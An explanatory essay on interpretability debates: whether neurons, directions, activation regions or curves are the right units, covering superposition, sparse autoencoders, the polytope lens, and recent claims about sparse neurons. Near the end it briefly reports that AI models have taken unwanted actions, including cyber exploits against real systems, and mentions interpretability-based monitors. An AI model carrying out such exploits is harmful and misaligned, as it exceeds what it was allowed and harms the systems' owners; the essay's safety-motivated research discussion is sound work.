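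With superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so no set of axes has one for each feature. Researchers therefore often train sparse autoencoders on the activations to find a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active for any input. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found directions that split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

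### The case for regions

In the last row of the table, doubling the activations for a cat ear leaves their direction unchanged but turns on the wheel neuron. The direction therefore has a clear meaning only up to a certain strength, and we can't find that limit from the direction alone. Black and colleagues saw a similar effect in InceptionV1, which changed its prediction from cougar to cheetah when they scaled up the hidden activations for an image of a cougar.

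Their solution, the "polytope lens", is to treat one layer's activation space as the input space of the rest of the network. The later neurons divide this space into activation regions, just as all the neurons divide the original input space. In the example, the wheel neuron's boundary is n₁ + n₂ = 1.5, and the ear direction crosses it at (1.5, 0), where the direction's effect changes.

Black and colleagues propose that the basic unit of meaning is a group of neighbouring regions. Two neighbours differ in the state of just one neuron, so the network should process inputs from both in similar ways unless that neuron has unusually large weights. In the worked network, turning on b₂ makes a large difference, changing the score's slope from 1 to −1, but a single neuron among thousands will usually matter less.

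### Testing regions on InceptionV1 and GPT-2

Black and colleagues first tested whether small neighbourhoods in activation space have a single meaning. They collected activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small and grouped nearby ones with a clustering program. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or DNA strings in GPT-2. They also clustered GPT-2's on/off patterns, measuring distance by the number of neurons that differ. This measure leaves out the size of every activation, but the clusters were still meaningful. One in an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one in a later layer grouped synonyms for groups of patients in medical trials.

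These results show that activation patterns retain much of the information in the activations. They are weaker evidence that regions are the right unit, because any network that treats similar inputs alike is likely to place them close together. A better test is whether a single direction passes through clusters with different meanings.

Black and colleagues ran something close to this test on the fourth layer of GPT-2 small. They found 64 directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds each activation vector by adding up shared parts, and checked which clusters of activation patterns lay closest to each direction. Most of the directions had one meaning, and the method found similar directions in InceptionV1. This result favours directions as the unit of explanation, and Black and colleagues accept that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer.

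They next predicted that neuron boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, they counted the neurons whose state differed between the two and divided that count by the distance between the two activation vectors. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower within classes. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network.

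A network can classify correctly without this pattern. In the worked network, (1.8, −1) and (2.2, −1) are both in class A, and b₂ switches on between them. The points are 0.4 apart in the first layer's activation space, so the density is 1/0.4 = 2.5. Between (2.2, −1) and (3, −1), the class changes but no neuron switches, so the density is 0. The InceptionV1 result therefore describes what training tends to produce in a large network.

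The last prediction was that scaling activations up or down would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. The evidence only partly supported it. As the researchers scaled activations down, they found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway to zero. The shell appeared in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in untrained networks. As they scaled activations up, the activations crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed many times.

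The decision boundary can run through a region, as it does in the worked network, so two inputs in the same region can get different predictions. This may explain some of these changes.

Regions also make it harder to describe combinations of properties. Ten directions can describe ten independent yes-or-no properties, but a clustering that puts each input in exactly one group needs 1,024 groups to cover every combination. Black and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for directions among the activation patterns instead of clustering them. They write that they are "not sure" whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

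### Reading directions after each ReLU

Defenders of directions reply that they never assumed the whole network was linear. They hold that directions have meanings in the spaces between the nonlinear steps, and that these steps turn one set of meaningful directions into another. In the table, n₁ is ambiguous, but after the next ReLU each neuron has a clear meaning in the first three rows. An explanation can describe how the weights and threshold produce that change without listing regions.

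This answers the objection that directions ignore nonlinearity, but the ear at double strength is still a problem. Transformers may largely avoid this problem because they normalise the activations going into each layer. A common method divides the activations by their root mean square (the square root of their average square). In the example, both (1, 0) and (2, 0) become (1.41, 0), which is below the wheel neuron's threshold, while a real wheel stays at (1, 1) and still activates the neuron. The strength of an isolated feature then can't change its meaning, which makes directions a more reliable way for a network to represent features.

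Supporters of regions accept that normalisation could have this effect. They add that if every boundary passes through the origin, scaling a point never moves it across a boundary, so regions become much like directions. But each layer is still nonlinear after normalisation, and different combinations of features can still interfere with one another. For example, the ear and nose together still become (1, 1). How much this interference matters depends on how often such combinations occur in real inputs.

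### Whether the shape of a region is noise

Critics also doubt that the exact shape of a single region means anything. Suppose a ReLU network with one input learns the curve sin x from 0 to π. Its output consists of straight pieces, and many arrangements of the corners fit the curve about equally well. The length of any one piece therefore depends mostly on chance factors, such as the starting weights and the choice of training examples.

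Averages over many pieces are more informative than individual pieces. A straight piece of length h that joins two points on a curve differs from the curve by up to about h²c/8, where c is the size of the curve's second derivative. At the peak of sin x, c is 1, so a piece of length 0.2 has an error of about 0.005. Where c is 0.1, a piece can be about three times as long with the same error. We should therefore expect more boundaries where the function curves more. On this view, boundary density is a rough measure of curvature, and region migration shows that curvature becomes concentrated near the decision boundary.

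Density is an imperfect measure because it counts every boundary equally, even where the output barely bends. In an online debate about the criticism, one mathematician suggested also recording how much the slope changes at each boundary. Someone replied that ordinary measures of curvature should be enough if the network is only approximating a smooth function.

The debate also concerned tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics that deals with piecewise-linear functions and describes a ReLU network's output as the difference between two convex functions. In the worked network, these can be b₁ and 2b₂ + 0.5, and the decision boundary is where they are equal. The critic argued that piecewise linearity is incidental, because smooth activation functions often work better, and that tropical geometry handles approximate equality and long chains of functions poorly. Defenders answered that they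 saw no fundamental obstacle, that related areas of geometry already include results about averages, and that tropical geometry has applications in linear programming. They did not show that the shape of an individual region is meaningful in a trained network, but researchers with better tools might still find that it is.

### A new case for single neurons

Single neurons regained support as a unit of explanation in 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feedforward neurons in language models are as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders. They used this finding to trace computations through the neurons themselves.

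In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, went further in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to the essay's preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron's poles appear to be its positive and negative responses, counted separately.

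Cammarata argues that much of the original evidence for superposition was misread. One InceptionV1 neuron fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as a sign that features are packed into neurons arbitrarily. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. Other neurons may acquire related meanings one after another. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

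IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports an objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. It is possible to understand how a neuron came to respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but someone who knows only that the neuron is active can't tell which meaning applies.

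The rise in the headline numbers also exaggerates the progress. In 2023, a project that Cammarata worked on counted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable, meaning that a short explanation written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, which is a different and probably easier standard.

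Goodfire followed the essay with more measurements. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model increased its loss by only 2.9%. This suggests only a small share of the activations matters much for a given input. It doesn't settle the question of superposition, because superposition also works best when few features are active at once.

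Even if each neuron had one clear meaning, we would still need to explain what neurons do in combination. Suppose n₁ in the table detects a shape that ears and wheels share. That is a single meaning, but the next layer still needs n₂ to tell an ear from a wheel. In the Hindustan Times report, Nanda raises a similar concern that a neuron with a harmless meaning could have a dangerous role when it fires with others.

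### Curves in activation space

Some features don't fit a single direction or a single neuron. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that language models arrange the months of the year in a loop. If we place the months evenly around a circle, the straight line from January to July passes through the centre, which is equally far from all twelve, while a path around the circle can pass through February, March and the other months in between.

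Goodfire tested this difference in a small model that predicts the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The model's activations for different car positions formed a curve. Moving the activations along this curve made the car in the predicted image move smoothly over the hills. Moving them in a straight line between two positions garbled the image or, where the line met the curve, made the car jump to another position.

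Sparse autoencoders can break such a curve into pieces. In a language model, Goodfire found a curve of words arranged by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder represented the curve with many separate features, including one for words beginning with "Port" and one for the word "Corporate" in titles. Each feature's label described a small part of the curve, but none mentioned rhyme.

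The car experiment is strong evidence that the model used the curve, because moving along it changed the output as expected. But the experiment involved a small model and a variable the researchers already knew about, so we can learn little from it about how much of a large language model such curves could explain. Directions are still useful as coordinates, since two are enough to locate a month on the circle, but it would be a mistake to expect each direction to have its own meaning. This fits the argument by Black and colleagues that a direction's meaning may hold only locally.

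### Moving away from complete explanations

Two leading research teams no longer aim mainly for a complete explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

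Much of the argument is about urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch fewer faults. They have also taken unwanted actions, including cyber exploits against real systems, and investigators need to know what a model represented internally when it acted. These are reasons to want useful answers soon, but they don't show that neurons, directions or regions are the wrong units.

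Lindsey also gives a reason that bears more directly on the search for a unit: a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
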